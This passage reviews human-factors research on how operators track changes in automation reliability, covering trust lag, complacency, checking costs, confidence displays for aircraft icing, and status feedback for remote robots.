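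A good record can also delay detection in a way that this experiment was not designed to show, because participants had to check every verdict. In ordinary work, operators tend to check reliable machines less often, and so collect less of the evidence that would reveal a drop. It also matters which parts they check. An inspector who re-examines only rejected parts will find the machine's false alarms but none of the scratches it misses, and could work for weeks without learning that the misses had doubled. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) addresses this problem by varying how much people saw of a decision aid and how noticeable its errors were. It assessed whether people's estimates tracked the aid's actual reliability and whether they matched it.

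### Estimates that lag

In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) had participants classify ships on a display with the help of an automated adviser. Participants learned the right answer each time and then estimated the chance that the adviser's next classification would be correct, which gave a numerical measure rather than the yes-or-no judgement of a button press. In one experiment the adviser's reliability switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships. In another it fell from 90% to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships and then returned to 90%. Nobody told the participants when it changed. A companion paper from 2023 used gentler changes, with an adviser that began at 90% or 60% and settled at 75%.

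On average, participants' estimates of the adviser's reliability moved towards the true figure, but they lagged behind it and did not fully reach it. After the adviser recovered from a spell of low reliability, people who had experienced that spell still underestimated its reliability. Participants were more likely to accept advice when they thought the adviser was more reliable than they were, but Hutchinson and colleagues found that a bad spell caused estimates and acceptance to diverge.

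Some lag is unavoidable for anyone who learns from single results. A standard model of such learning is the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + *r* × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 if the machine was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *r* is the learning rate. Suppose a machine falls from 90% to 80%. With *r* = 0.05, the operator's estimate covers half the distance in about 14 cases, but chance runs of hits and errors keep moving it by about 6 points either way. With *r* = 0.01, these swings shrink to about 3 points, but covering half the distance takes 69 cases. No value of *r* makes the estimate both quick and steady. Across the group, the ship-classification estimates fit best with a version of this rule that keeps a slow estimate and a fast one, and switches to the fast one when the two are far enough apart. Someone who learns this way will respond promptly to a collapse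 but may never switch for a small decline. Individuals varied a lot, and some participants' estimates fit best with no learning, especially when the adviser had dropped only to 70%.

### Trust that keeps rising after the drop

Trust can change even more slowly. In the picture-memory experiment by Yang and colleagues, a correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on a 100-point scale, depending on whether the participant's own answers were right. A wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0 points. Because failures are much less common than successes, their larger effect on trust may protect less against silent degradation than it seems to.

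Taking rough middle values of the measured changes, trust rose by 1.5 points when the aid was right and fell by 4.3 points when it was wrong. At those rates, trust in an aid that is right 90% of the time rises by about 0.9 points per trial. If the aid drops to 80%, trust should still rise by about 0.3 points per trial, and it would begin to fall only if reliability went below about 74%. The exact break-even point depends on which of the measured changes one uses, and trust cannot rise above 100, the top of the scale. Still, the calculation suggests that an operator who is getting used to a new machine could see its errors double and continue to trust it a little more over time. No participant in this experiment experienced a drop, since each aid's reliability was fixed. Average trust after the last trial was 57 with the 70% aid, 74 with the 80% aid and 82 with the 90% aid.

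Holland and Neyedli (2025) did change the reliability in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*. Eighty people judged whether images contained more orange or more blue, a difference of 51 to 49, while an automated assistant recommended an answer. In half the design, the assistant went from 100% correct to 50% over six blocks of 50 trials, and in the other half it went from 50% to 100%. Participants saw the right answer after every trial and rated their trust after every tenth.

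Trust did not rise or fall with the assistant's reliability. People who began with the perfect assistant trusted it more throughout, even at the end, when it was no better than a coin toss. Yet the accuracy of their answers rose and fell with the assistant's, so they must have been following its recommendations at least sometimes. Holland and Neyedli read this as complacency, and they may be right. But when an image is very hard to judge, following an assistant that is right 70% of the time can still be the best available policy, and doing so would not be complacent. Continuing to trust it as though it were perfect would still be a failure of resolution.

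An earlier experiment with the same task gave no feedback on accuracy, and trust changed more. Trust in the declining assistant held up at first and then fell. Trust in the assistant that improved from 50% also fell, even as its accuracy became perfect. Trust rose with reliability only in a further group, whose assistant started out right 70% of the time. It is odd that trust changed less in the later study, because the feedback should have made changes in reliability easier to see. The earlier study recruited mostly from a university's student pool, while the later one used an online labour market, which could explain part of the difference.

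A repair can go unannounced, just as a fault can, as the case of the assistant that improved shows. If the technician cleans the lens at station A overnight and tells nobody, the operator has to discover the improvement from the same limited evidence.

Similar results have turned up with newer AI systems. In *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed that tracks people's trust while they use an AI system, measured trust did not change at all in 16 of 25 events in which the machine's side got worse. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) examined how well people perform after a much larger decline, using a chess experiment in which the quality of an AI's advice fell from 80% to 20% after the 20th of 30 trials. Players had ended up with a good move about 70% of the time before the drop, but did so only 21% of the time over the next five trials and 33% over the last five. An ideal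 observer who learned whether each piece of advice was good would need about five trials to be sure of such a collapse. The moves that players chose before seeing any advice did not get worse in the same way, so the damage came from how they used the advice. Their slow recovery doesn't prove that they were slow to notice the drop, because they may have realised that the advice had gone bad well before they worked out when to ignore it.

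### What an announcement would have to improve on

Tan, Hutchinson, Holland and their colleagues did not test a group of participants who learned of the drop from the machine, so their results show how people cope without a status report but not how much better they would do with one. The earlier colour experiment came closest, since its instructions said that the assistant's accuracy might vary from place to place, but they did not tell participants when it had dropped.

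The scratch-detection results give a rough upper limit on how much a warning could have helped in that task. When the aid fell from 90% to 80% reliability, a typical participant was more likely than not to have reported the drop by trial 40. By then the aid had made about four more errors than it would have at its old reliability. For the 5-point drop, a typical participant reached that point between trials 80 and 100, again after four or five extra errors. A warning at the moment of the drop could have prevented no more than those extra errors, and participants had a chance to catch them without it because they were checking every verdict anyway.

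A warning would probably be more valuable outside the laboratory. Participants had good reason to expect a drop, since two thirds of the scenarios contained one, and looking for it was part of their job. An operator whose machine has run well for a year doesn't expect a drop and checks only a fraction of the machine's output. But a warning helps only if people act on it, and the participants in Holland and Neyedli's study saw the right answer 300 times without changing how much they trusted the assistant. To test whether a warning helps, an experimenter could repeat the scratch task with a lamp that lights in half of the scenarios with a drop, let participants choose how many verdicts to check, and count the scratches that go undetected.

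## How operators divide their attention

Unlike the people in the scratch-detection experiment, working operators have to limit their checks, because checking the machine takes time from their other tasks. A status report can help them decide which cases to check.

### The cost of checking

Suppose a machine is degraded 20% of the time. It gets 30% of cases wrong while degraded and 1% wrong otherwise. A check catches every error. Each check counts as a loss of 1 unit, and each missed error counts as a loss of 10. In 100 cases, the machine makes an average of 6 errors in the 20 it handles while degraded and 0.8 in the other 80.

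| Policy | Checks | Missed errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check only the degraded cases | 20 | 0.8 | 28 |
| Check nothing | 0 | 6.8 | 68 |
| Check everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Only an operator who knows when the machine is degraded can follow the policy with the lowest total loss. Without a warning or a known pattern, the operator knows only that the machine is wrong 6.8% of the time, so each check adds 1 to the total loss and prevents an average of 0.68. Checking a random half of the cases would bring the total loss to 84, which is still worse than checking none. The best fixed policy is therefore to check nothing, even though each check in a degraded period would have prevented a loss of 3.

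A perfectly accurate warning saves 40 units here. It would save the most, about 68 units, if a missed error cost 14.7 units, because checking everything and checking nothing would then be equally bad for an operator without the warning. As with the inspection machines, the warning has no value when the stakes are very low or very high, here when a missed error costs less than 3.3 units or more than 100.

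An operator without a warning might do better than a fixed policy if degraded cases come together, since finding one error suggests that more will follow. Suppose all 20 come in a single run. The operator checks every fifth case until an error turns up, then checks every case until the run ends. This reduces the loss from 68 to about 63. But the operator can't see when the run ends, and might need eight correct verdicts in a row to conclude that checking every case is no longer worthwhile. Those extra checks would cancel the gain. Sampling works better when degraded periods are long, because finding one error then helps with many later cases.

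How much an operator gives up by checking the machine also depends on what else they have to do. An operator with no other work gives up almost nothing and might as well check everything, but one who is also flying an aircraft gives up a lot.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. The users said they checked its output less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time, and after it had repeatedly done well. Some skipped checks deliberately, while others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention, as one did on discovering that an article the AI had cited did not exist.

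The same researchers then had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a defect but passed the automatic tests, or had a defect that made the tests fail. Participants readily noticed the faulty code when the tests failed, but when it passed, they often missed the defect and felt highly confident. Some had checked the code, but only in a generic way that could not have exposed the defect. Others found evidence of it and misread it.

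A warning is much less useful if checks are this weak. If each check in the invented example caught only half the errors, checking the degraded cases would result in a loss of 58 units instead of 28. The warning would then reduce the loss by 10 units instead of 40, because it helps operators decide when to check but doesn't help them recognize errors.

### More failures caught when reliability varied

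In the cost example, changes in reliability that the operator cannot see bring no benefit, because a machine that was wrong 6.8% of the time throughout would cost the same 68 if nobody checked it. But *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) found that operators with several tasks caught far more failures when a machine's reliability kept changing than when it was constant. This is the strongest evidence against the simple claim that people supervise a consistent machine better.

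Forty people took part in two experiments on a computer-based flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the multi-task experiment, with 24 adults, more fully. Participants used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them at a set level. They also supervised an automatic system that monitored four meters for abnormal readings.

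When a meter's pointer moved out of range, the automation normally turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on. The participant then had 10 seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key before the fault cleared. Each 10-minute block had 16 such malfunctions, at unpredictable moments.

| Condition | Malfunctions caught by the automation in each block | Left for the operator |
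|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 of 16 (56.25%) | 7 |
| Variable reliability | 14 and 9 in alternate blocks | 2 and 7 in alternate blocks |

Each participant completed 12 blocks over four sessions. The experimenters told participants to focus on tracking and fuel, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. In the last two blocks, the experimenters turned the automation off, leaving all 16 malfunctions to the participant.

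The variable-reliability group detected significantly more failures than the constant-reliability group in all but the first of the 12 blocks. Its detection rate exceeded 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. When the automation shut down, the constant group improved but did not reach the variable group's level.

A higher failure rate does not explain why the variable group did better, because the automation caught an average of about 72% of malfunctions in both conditions. Within the constant group, people whose automation caught 56.25% of malfunctions did not differ significantly from those whose automation caught 87.5%. But the experiment had only 24 participants and could easily have missed a modest difference between the two subgroups.

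Varying reliability helped operators detect failures only when they had other work. When monitoring was the only task, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. That fits the idea that operators ration attention, since checking the machine takes little attention from other work when nothing else needs doing. But the attention that checking requires does not explain why varying reliability helped busy operators so much.

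Parasuraman and colleagues drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment to explain how operators monitor machines. People form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and each similar encounter reinforces that view. They have little reason to reconsider if the machine always behaves the same way, but may stay open to the possibility of failure if its performance keeps changing.

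### What the result implies about announcements

The researchers found that people and automation together performed better in the variable condition, so the operators' extra vigilance more than made up for any extra failures. The variable automation left an average of 4.5 malfunctions per block to the operator. If operators caught 80% of them, 0.9 went uncorrected. To do as well with the constant 87.5% automation, operators would have had to catch 55% of the two malfunctions it missed.

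The experiment does not show that unannounced changes in reliability are better than announced ones, because no condition announced the machine's state. The green light stayed on through every automation failure. The variable condition also followed a regular 10-minute schedule, so a participant who worked it out could have predicted the bad blocks, though not the individual failures within them. This pattern is quite different from that of a loose cable that causes errors in scattered bursts.

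A machine that announces a degraded state also varies in reliability. At station A, the operator sees the lamp go on and off every shift, which may likewise prevent a fixed view of the machine. A direct test would add a third group to the 1992 experiment, with the same alternating reliability and a lamp that lit during the low-reliability blocks. If Langer's explanation is right, this group should stay at least as alert as the variable group and could save some of its effort for those blocks. But if the lamp rarely lit, it might not keep operators alert.

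Saving that effort matters because attention to the machine takes attention away from other tasks. This effect was hard to detect here, since the variable group did not do significantly worse at tracking or fuel management. But another experiment in the same report suggests that the tasks competed for attention. Automating monitoring or fuel management improved tracking, and automating tracking or fuel management made people faster at monitoring. Practice generally reduced these gains. Fuel scores in that experiment also varied so much between people that an apparent improvement was not significant, so the fuel task may be a poor way to detect a small loss of attention.

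Two hours of laboratory testing also provide little evidence of how long such vigilance can last. Someone who stays alert through 12 short blocks may not stay equally alert through a year of shifts. If changing reliability keeps operators alert by making them uncertain, the effect may fade as they get used to the changes.

### Automation that almost never fails

Operators would probably refuse to use a system that missed 7 of every 16 malfunctions. Most automation in actual use fails much less often, and experimenters have tried to reproduce this by making it fail only once. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) included a single automation failure in a monitoring session. People who had other tasks often missed the failure, and they missed it more often when it happened late in the session than when it happened early.

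Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, spread the wait for a failure over three sessions. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. They monitored worse when the system was more reliable, and realistic levels of reliability impaired their monitoring severely. They also monitored worse when they had more experience with the system and when the displays were more demanding to read.

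The effect of reliability seems to conflict with the 1992 experiment, where 56.25% and 87.5% reliability gave similar results. But both of those machines failed at least twice every 10 minutes, which often reminded participants that failures happened. A machine that works for hours without a fault provides no such reminders. The effect of experience also suggests that practice can't be relied on to keep operators checking. Operators become more skilled with time, but if the machine is very reliable, most of what they experience is evidence that checking is unnecessary.

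As reliability rose in both of Bailey and Scerbo's studies, trust rose and monitoring got worse. This alone does not show that trust caused the decline, because higher reliability could have caused both changes. Bailey (2004) also compared individuals in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, a dissertation on two closely matching experiments. People who reported more trust in automation, more confidence in it and more frequent use of it monitored less well overall. This is better evidence that trust is linked to worse monitoring, although these people may differ in other ways too.

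The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency occurs in both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it. It similarly concludes that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, in which people follow a decision aid's wrong advice or fail to act because the aid did not prompt them. The review attributes both problems largely to where people direct their attention.

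### When infrequent checking is sensible

An operator can miss a failure without being complacent, because someone who divides attention well between several tasks will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. Moray (2003) objected that researchers had inferred complacency from poor detection without working out how often a good operator should have looked. Moray used "complacency" only for looking less often than is optimal, "scepticism" for looking more often, and "eutactic" behaviour for looking at the optimal rate.

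In the 1992 experiment, a missed malfunction lasted 10 seconds, so a participant who glanced at the meters every 10 seconds, or 60 times per block, could in principle see every one. That participant would catch two malfunctions per block with the 87.5% automation, or one for every 30 glances, and seven with the 56.25% automation, or about one for every nine. Someone who glanced every 20 seconds would catch only half the malfunctions, but this could still be optimal if looking away from the tracking task hurt tracking enough.

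The experimenters told participants to focus on the other tasks and also to catch every failure the automation missed. They did not say how much worse tracking could get in return for one more detection, so nobody could calculate from the instructions how often participants should check the automation. The experimenters recorded detections and response times, which do not show how often participants checked.

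*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* responds to Moray's challenge by assigning penalties to the ways people divide attention in this kind of flight simulation. In the model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. The simple glance calculation instead calls for fewer looks at a more reliable machine, so the best strategy evidently depends on how one sets the penalties. When the researchers applied the model to published data, people using constant, highly reliable automation incurred higher penalties than others, but their monitoring became more efficient over time. If growing complacency had caused their poor monitoring, it should have become less efficient.

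Even so, sensible rationing of attention probably does not explain everything in the 1992 experiment. The variable group caught many more failures without measurably neglecting its other tasks, which suggests that the constant group could have done the same. Rationing explains the last two blocks even less well. Once the automation shut down, operators had 16 malfunctions per block to catch, so a glance was eight times as likely to reveal one as it had been with the 87.5% automation, yet the constant group still caught fewer than the variable group. Part of the gap may be due to the time people needed to notice that the automation had stopped working, but they had 20 minutes, and the variable group had to notice it too.

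Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article from an aviation consultancy, quotes Moray and Inagaki's (2000) argument that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be poor system design. The article recommends safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones's distinction between people who take a risk because they do not perceive it and people who perceive it and judge it acceptable.

In one of the article's cases, railway workers near Doncaster had walked back from a work site unharmed without stopping the trains. After lunch they assumed they could do it again, and had a near miss. A report that a train was approaching might have changed their minds if they had failed to perceive the danger, but it would have had less effect on anyone who knew the danger and accepted it.

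### Telling operators when to look

*Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to testing the effect of an announcement. Participants supervised simulated air traffic with automation that found and resolved conflicts, in which aircraft would come too close together. Some were told its reliability would be constant, and others that it would vary. The automation failed only once, when participants expected either high or low reliability.

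Participants detected the failure better when they expected low reliability. There had been no earlier failures, so experience of them cannot explain the difference. Information about when a machine is likely to fail can therefore direct an operator's attention even if the operator has never seen it fail. Such information is more useful for this comparison than general advice to be careful, which gives an operator no reason to look harder at one moment than another.

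However, the information came from the experimenters, so the result does not show that people would respond equally well to a machine's own status report. The difference between high and low expectations also does not show that detection improved overall, because warnings about bad periods might have made people more vigilant, reassurance about good periods might have made them less vigilant, or both. In the cost example, the operator wants to shift attention from good periods to bad ones, provided that the information is right.

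Bowden and colleagues also found that automation reduced participants' workload without improving their performance on the tasks they still did by hand. The cost example assumes that every unnecessary check an operator avoids is worth 1 unit, but if the operator does nothing useful with the time saved, avoiding the check may provide rest without getting more work done.

Aids that direct attention can also draw it away from the cases they miss. In a later air traffic simulation, 192 participants used one or both of two kinds of automation. A highlighting aid marked conflicts and near-misses but left participants to resolve the conflicts, while a more advanced system resolved them automatically. When the advanced system failed but the highlighting still worked, participants noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had only the advanced system, and their miss rate was 8 percentage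 points lower.

When the highlighting failed as well, the benefit reversed, and the miss rate was 15 percentage points higher than for people who had only the advanced system. Among participants who had only highlighting that failed, it was 42 points higher. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, found that people with less advanced automation resolved the conflicts it missed faster than people with more advanced automation. The two results are compatible because one concerns how often people miss a failure and the other how quickly they deal with it.

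The highlighting described the traffic rather than the automation's own condition, so it was not a status report. But participants seem to have treated an unmarked pair of aircraft as safe, much as an operator might take an unlit warning lamp as proof that a machine is working normally. Because the highlighting saved them from searching the whole display, they were vulnerable when it failed to mark a conflict.

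## Confidence and status displays in aircraft and robots

Designers can tell operators how often a machine is right overall, for example 75% of the time, or they can add a confidence display that shows how likely it is to be right in the current case. Only the confidence display can help operators decide which cases to doubt, and only if its figures are accurate.

Suppose an aid chooses between two diagnoses. Its confidence is high in half of all cases, where it is right 90% of the time, and low in the other half, where it is right 60% of the time. The operator's own diagnosis is right 70% of the time in both halves.

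| What the operator does | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 70% |
| Always follows the aid | 75% |
| Follows high-confidence advice, otherwise uses own diagnosis | 80% |
| Follows high-confidence advice, otherwise picks the opposite of the advice | 65% |

The display raises this operator's accuracy by 5 percentage points, but only because the operator is more accurate than the aid when the aid's confidence is low. Someone whose own diagnosis was right 55% of the time would do better to follow even the low-confidence advice, and so would gain nothing from using the display to decide when to follow the aid. The last row shows that a display can do harm when it leads operators to pick the opposite of low-confidence advice, which helps only if that advice is wrong more than half the time.

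### Ice on the wing or the tail

Some of the main experiments on such displays concern ice on aircraft. Ice reduces an aircraft's performance, makes it harder to control, and can lead to a stall, in which the wing or tailplane suddenly loses lift. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a project to estimate these effects during flight and show them to the crew. Sensors at the time mainly detected the ice itself.

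Icing degrades an aircraft, and the crew may get little warning. The project's researchers sent a survey to 6,407 regional airline pilots, and 93% of the 386 who replied said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. But pilots can't see every surface, particularly the tailplane, and have no reason to look unless they already suspect ice. An autopilot can also mask the effect of ice on the controls.

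Pilots need to know whether ice is on the wing or the tail because the standard stall recoveries are roughly opposite, and using the wrong one can make matters worse. After a wing stall the pilot lowers the nose and adds power, while after a tailplane stall the pilot pulls back on the controls and retracts the flaps.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested two displays meant to help pilots deal with ice on the aircraft. They divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine. One group had a status display, which showed where the ice was and left the response to the pilot. Another had a command display, which recommended a response. The baseline group had neither. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking ice can cause. Eight approaches involved wing ice, eight tailplane ice and four no ice. The displays were right 70% of the time.

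Both displays helped when they were right and did harm when they were wrong. Bragg and colleagues give stall rates of 30% without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. If these rates held for all encounters with ice, an aid that was right 70% of the time would produce stalls in

0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89% ≈ 39%

of them, which is more than the 30% without any aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time just to break even. This is only a rough calculation, because Bragg and colleagues do not say how many encounters each rate covers or how the rates differed between the two displays.

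Wrong information did more harm on a command display than on a status display, and more harm when the icing condition was unfamiliar. A pilot with a status display still has to choose the response, which probably gives them another chance to notice that the diagnosis doesn't fit. Bragg and colleagues suggest using command displays when pilots must respond at once, even at the risk of a wrong response. They prefer status displays when there is more time or a wrong action would have serious consequences.

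Both displays described the aircraft but did not show how likely the aid was to be right, so even a pilot who knew the 70% figure could not tell from the display which warnings to doubt.

### Adding the aid's own confidence

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether showing pilots a decision aid's confidence would help them. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that used a neural network to help them detect and handle icing. Fifteen pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other 15 saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

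The pilots who saw updated confidence information had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working.

An example shows why the aid's current confidence should affect that decision. Suppose the right response fails to bring a quick improvement in 40% of encounters and the wrong response fails in 90%. A pilot follows the advice of the aid from the earlier table and sees no quick improvement. If the aid's confidence was high, the chance that its diagnosis was wrong rises from 10% to 20%, and the pilot should persist. If its confidence was low, the chance rises from 40% to 60%, and the pilot should switch. A pilot who knew only that the aid was right 75% of the time would put the chance at 43% in both cases and would never switch.

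This experiment comes close to a fair test of announcing reduced capability, because both groups had the same kind of aid and the comparison group also had information about its reliability. But no group had a changing display that was uninformative, so the display might have helped partly by drawing attention to the aid.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, note that many of McGuirl and Sarter's pilots said they always disagreed with low-confidence advice. These pilots therefore rejected some correct advice, which is disuse. Even so, the confidence display reduced stalls overall. Pilots may gain a lot from knowing when to doubt an aid, even if they follow too simple a rule for its low-confidence advice.

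### Confidence displays that brought no overall gain

Tatasciore and colleagues found that labelling advice with the system's confidence had no overall effect on accuracy, decision time, workload, trust or perceived usability. In their experiment, 131 students chose the better of two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice that was right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, each piece of advice was labelled to show whether the system was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The other 64 saw no label.

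The students did use the labels, though. When a label showed lower confidence, they rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice. They also took longer to decide and reported a higher workload. The labels made them more sceptical of some advice but no better at telling good advice from bad.

Each student also worked through 100 missions with more information about how the system had reached its recommendation, including the environmental factors it had considered and their projected effects. This improved accuracy, sped up decisions, reduced workload and raised trust. The two kinds of information probably help with different parts of the job, since a confidence label can show an operator when to check the advice and an explanation may help them check it. But if the labels had led students to look at the explanation more carefully, we would expect the labels to help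 more when students had the fuller explanation, and they did not.

Other results are mixed too. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange. Showing them how certain an aid was did not help, whether as a rating, as odds or as a percentage. But alarms with several levels of likelihood have sometimes worked better than alarms that are only on or off.

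*The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) gives enough detail to show how well people used a confidence figure. Its 41 students saw simulated radar images for one second each and judged whether each one contained a target. On most trials, an aid gave a 25%, 50% or 75% chance that a target was present. These figures were accurate, since targets appeared in exactly those proportions. The table shows the results for the clearer images, with 24 trials at each confidence level. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's reported averages.

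| Aid's confidence in a target | Images with a target | "Target" answers | False alarms | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18 | 18.4 | 3.8 | 70% |
| 50% | 12 | 12.5 | 4.8 | 62% |
| 25% | 6 | 8.2 | 4.7 | 70% |

Participants clearly adjusted to the aid's confidence. Spain and Bliss also saw a drawback, which they liken to automation bias. The false alarm rate rose from 26% of the images without a target at the lowest confidence to 63% at the highest. But the number of false alarms fell slightly, because far fewer images lacked a target at high confidence. A person with good reason to expect a target should also need less evidence to report one.

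Participants did slightly worse with both the images and accurate confidence figures than they could have done with the confidence figures alone. At the 75% and 25% confidence levels, they were right about 70% of the time. If they had ignored the images and always answered "target" at 75% and "no target" at 25%, they would have been right 75% of the time.

The aid's reputation also mattered when the images were poor. Spain and Bliss described the aid to some participants as an advanced expert system and to others as an obsolete one. When both groups saw the same confidence figure of 75%, those told it was advanced reported a target in 20.3 of 24 trials, compared with 17.8 for the others.

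### Feedback about the machine or about the operator

Operators can also learn from feedback on past results. *Feedback on system or operator performance* (Sarter and Lu, 2019) compared feedback about the automation's performance with feedback about the operator's own. The comparison is useful because people choose between automatic and manual control partly by weighing their trust in the automation against their self-confidence, as Lee and Moray found in the pasteurisation plant.

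Two groups of ten people identified targets with an automated aid. In four scenarios, the aid's reliability changed by different amounts and for different lengths of time. Feedback about the automation helped people adjust their estimates of its reliability sooner, especially when the change was large and long-lasting. But the type of feedback did not affect their trust ratings or their performance.

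With only ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on trust or performance. Still, the result shows that operators can form a more accurate belief about a machine's reliability without any measurable change in their trust or performance. Trust also did not respond to feedback in Holland and Neyedli's study.

### Remote robots that became unreliable

The operator of a remote robot can take control and hand it back many times during a task, so researchers can watch reliance change. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), people operated a robot in scenarios hard enough that they had to use its autonomous mode. The experimenters made the robot less reliable for set periods at different points in different runs.

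The drops affected people's trust, how often and when they switched modes, and how well they thought they had performed. A statistical analysis linked people's trust more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance. Trust ratings may therefore partly reflect how people feel about their own driving, which makes it harder to use them as a measure of how people judge the machine.

In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) measured trust during the run as well as after it. They found that a drop in reliability early in a run lowered trust at the time, but questionnaires completed afterwards, when people had seen the robot work properly for some time, did not show this loss. Trust also lagged behind changes in the robot's reliability (inertia).

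The 2013 study also tested whether showing operators the robot's confidence helped. The roboticist Holly Yanco, who worked on both studies, gives further details in a set of slides, *Designing Robots for Humans*. Operators had to follow the correct path, avoid hitting objects, finish quickly and complete secondary tasks, and their pay depended on how well they did. Twelve people worked without confidence feedback and 16 worked with it. Those with feedback divided control between themselves and the robot more effectively, but they also switched modes more often and had a higher workload. Trust did not differ between the two groups.

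This is roughly what we would expect if feedback improves resolution, because operators can change when they rely on the robot without trusting it more on average.

The comparison has weaknesses, however. The operators without feedback averaged 37 years old, compared with 22 for those with it, and younger people may differ in how readily they switch modes. Finding no difference in trust among so few participants also doesn't show that the two groups trusted the robot equally.

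### The extra work of watching a display

A confidence display gives operators one more thing to watch, and any extra mode changes it prompts also take effort. Bragg and colleagues raise a similar concern about pilots, who already have a great deal to look at. They report promising results from conveying icing information through vibration instead, in a simulator study of 24 pilots.

Yanco recommends giving operators feedback only when the robot is failing. This should reduce their workload, but they may then trust the absence of a warning too much, as with the unlit lamp at the inspection station.

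A drone experiment suggests another reason for using selective warnings. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, had people inspect roads for potholes, either manually or with the drone's automatic system. Bad weather made the automatic system less reliable than manual inspection. Participants could clearly see and hear the weather, and a reliability indicator showed a large drop, but people who had only this indicator kept using the automatic system about as much as before.

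Groups that also received a cue to reconsider their trust were better at telling potholes from sound road during the bad weather, most clearly when the cue was verbal, although overall accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. A status report can therefore be correct, visible and easy to interpret without changing what operators do. A well-timed prompt may work better than a constant indicator.

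Status information can also reduce workload. In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025), high-level descriptions of a remote robot's situation reduced operators' perceived workload and helped them change the robot's level of autonomy faster when necessary. The effect may depend on what the display replaces. A summary that saves an operator from interpreting raw video could reduce the total work, while a confidence meter beside the same video adds to it.

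### What trust ratings miss

The robot experiments show why a trust rating alone is a poor way to judge a status display. If Desai and colleagues had collected only trust ratings in 2013, they would have concluded that confidence feedback made no difference. They would have missed that it improved the way people shared control but increased their workload.

In its report to the US National Science Foundation, published by the grants database Grantome, the team found that operators trusted a robot more when they were less aware of its situation. A designer who judged interfaces by trust ratings alone could therefore choose the one that best hid the robot's problems. The team also concluded that status feedback increases workload but can improve trust, so the lack of a trust effect in 2013 may not hold for every display.

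Higher trust does not always mean more use of automation. In the semantics study, people with higher trust in the system responded to the high-level information by driving the robot manually more often. They may have trusted the information enough to act on it by taking over.

Trust is better measured by recording how people share control with a machine as well as how much they say they trust it. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment* (2022) records both in a navigation task where the operator can switch freely between driving the robot and letting it drive itself. When operators received a report of the robot's expected ability before the task, their use of the robot matched its ability more closely and performance improved, but their self-reported trust rose only slightly. Because the report came beforehand, operators could plan around it without having to watch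 another display while driving.

*A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* recommends that experiments measure calibration, the timing of interventions, and recovery after errors, not just trust. For a status display, the most useful comparison is between what operators do when the machine is working well and when it isn't.

### Explanations do not cancel errors

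Some designers hope that a robot will keep people's trust after a mistake if it shows them its reasoning. Wright, Chen and Lakhmani tested this for the US Army with a simulated ground robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers (*Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, 2020). The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes the study. Participants watched several teams cross a training course and rated the robots. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misunderstood an event and did the wrong thing.

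The robot always displayed its actions, the reasons for them and the outcome it expected. In some trials it also displayed the logic behind its decisions. With either display, participants who witnessed an error trusted the robot less and rated it as less reliable. Their ratings recovered slowly as long as it made no more errors, but they remained less confident in their own assessments of its reliability until the end. They also found the unreliable robot less likable, intelligent and safe. Displaying the logic did raise trust when the robot was collecting or filtering information.

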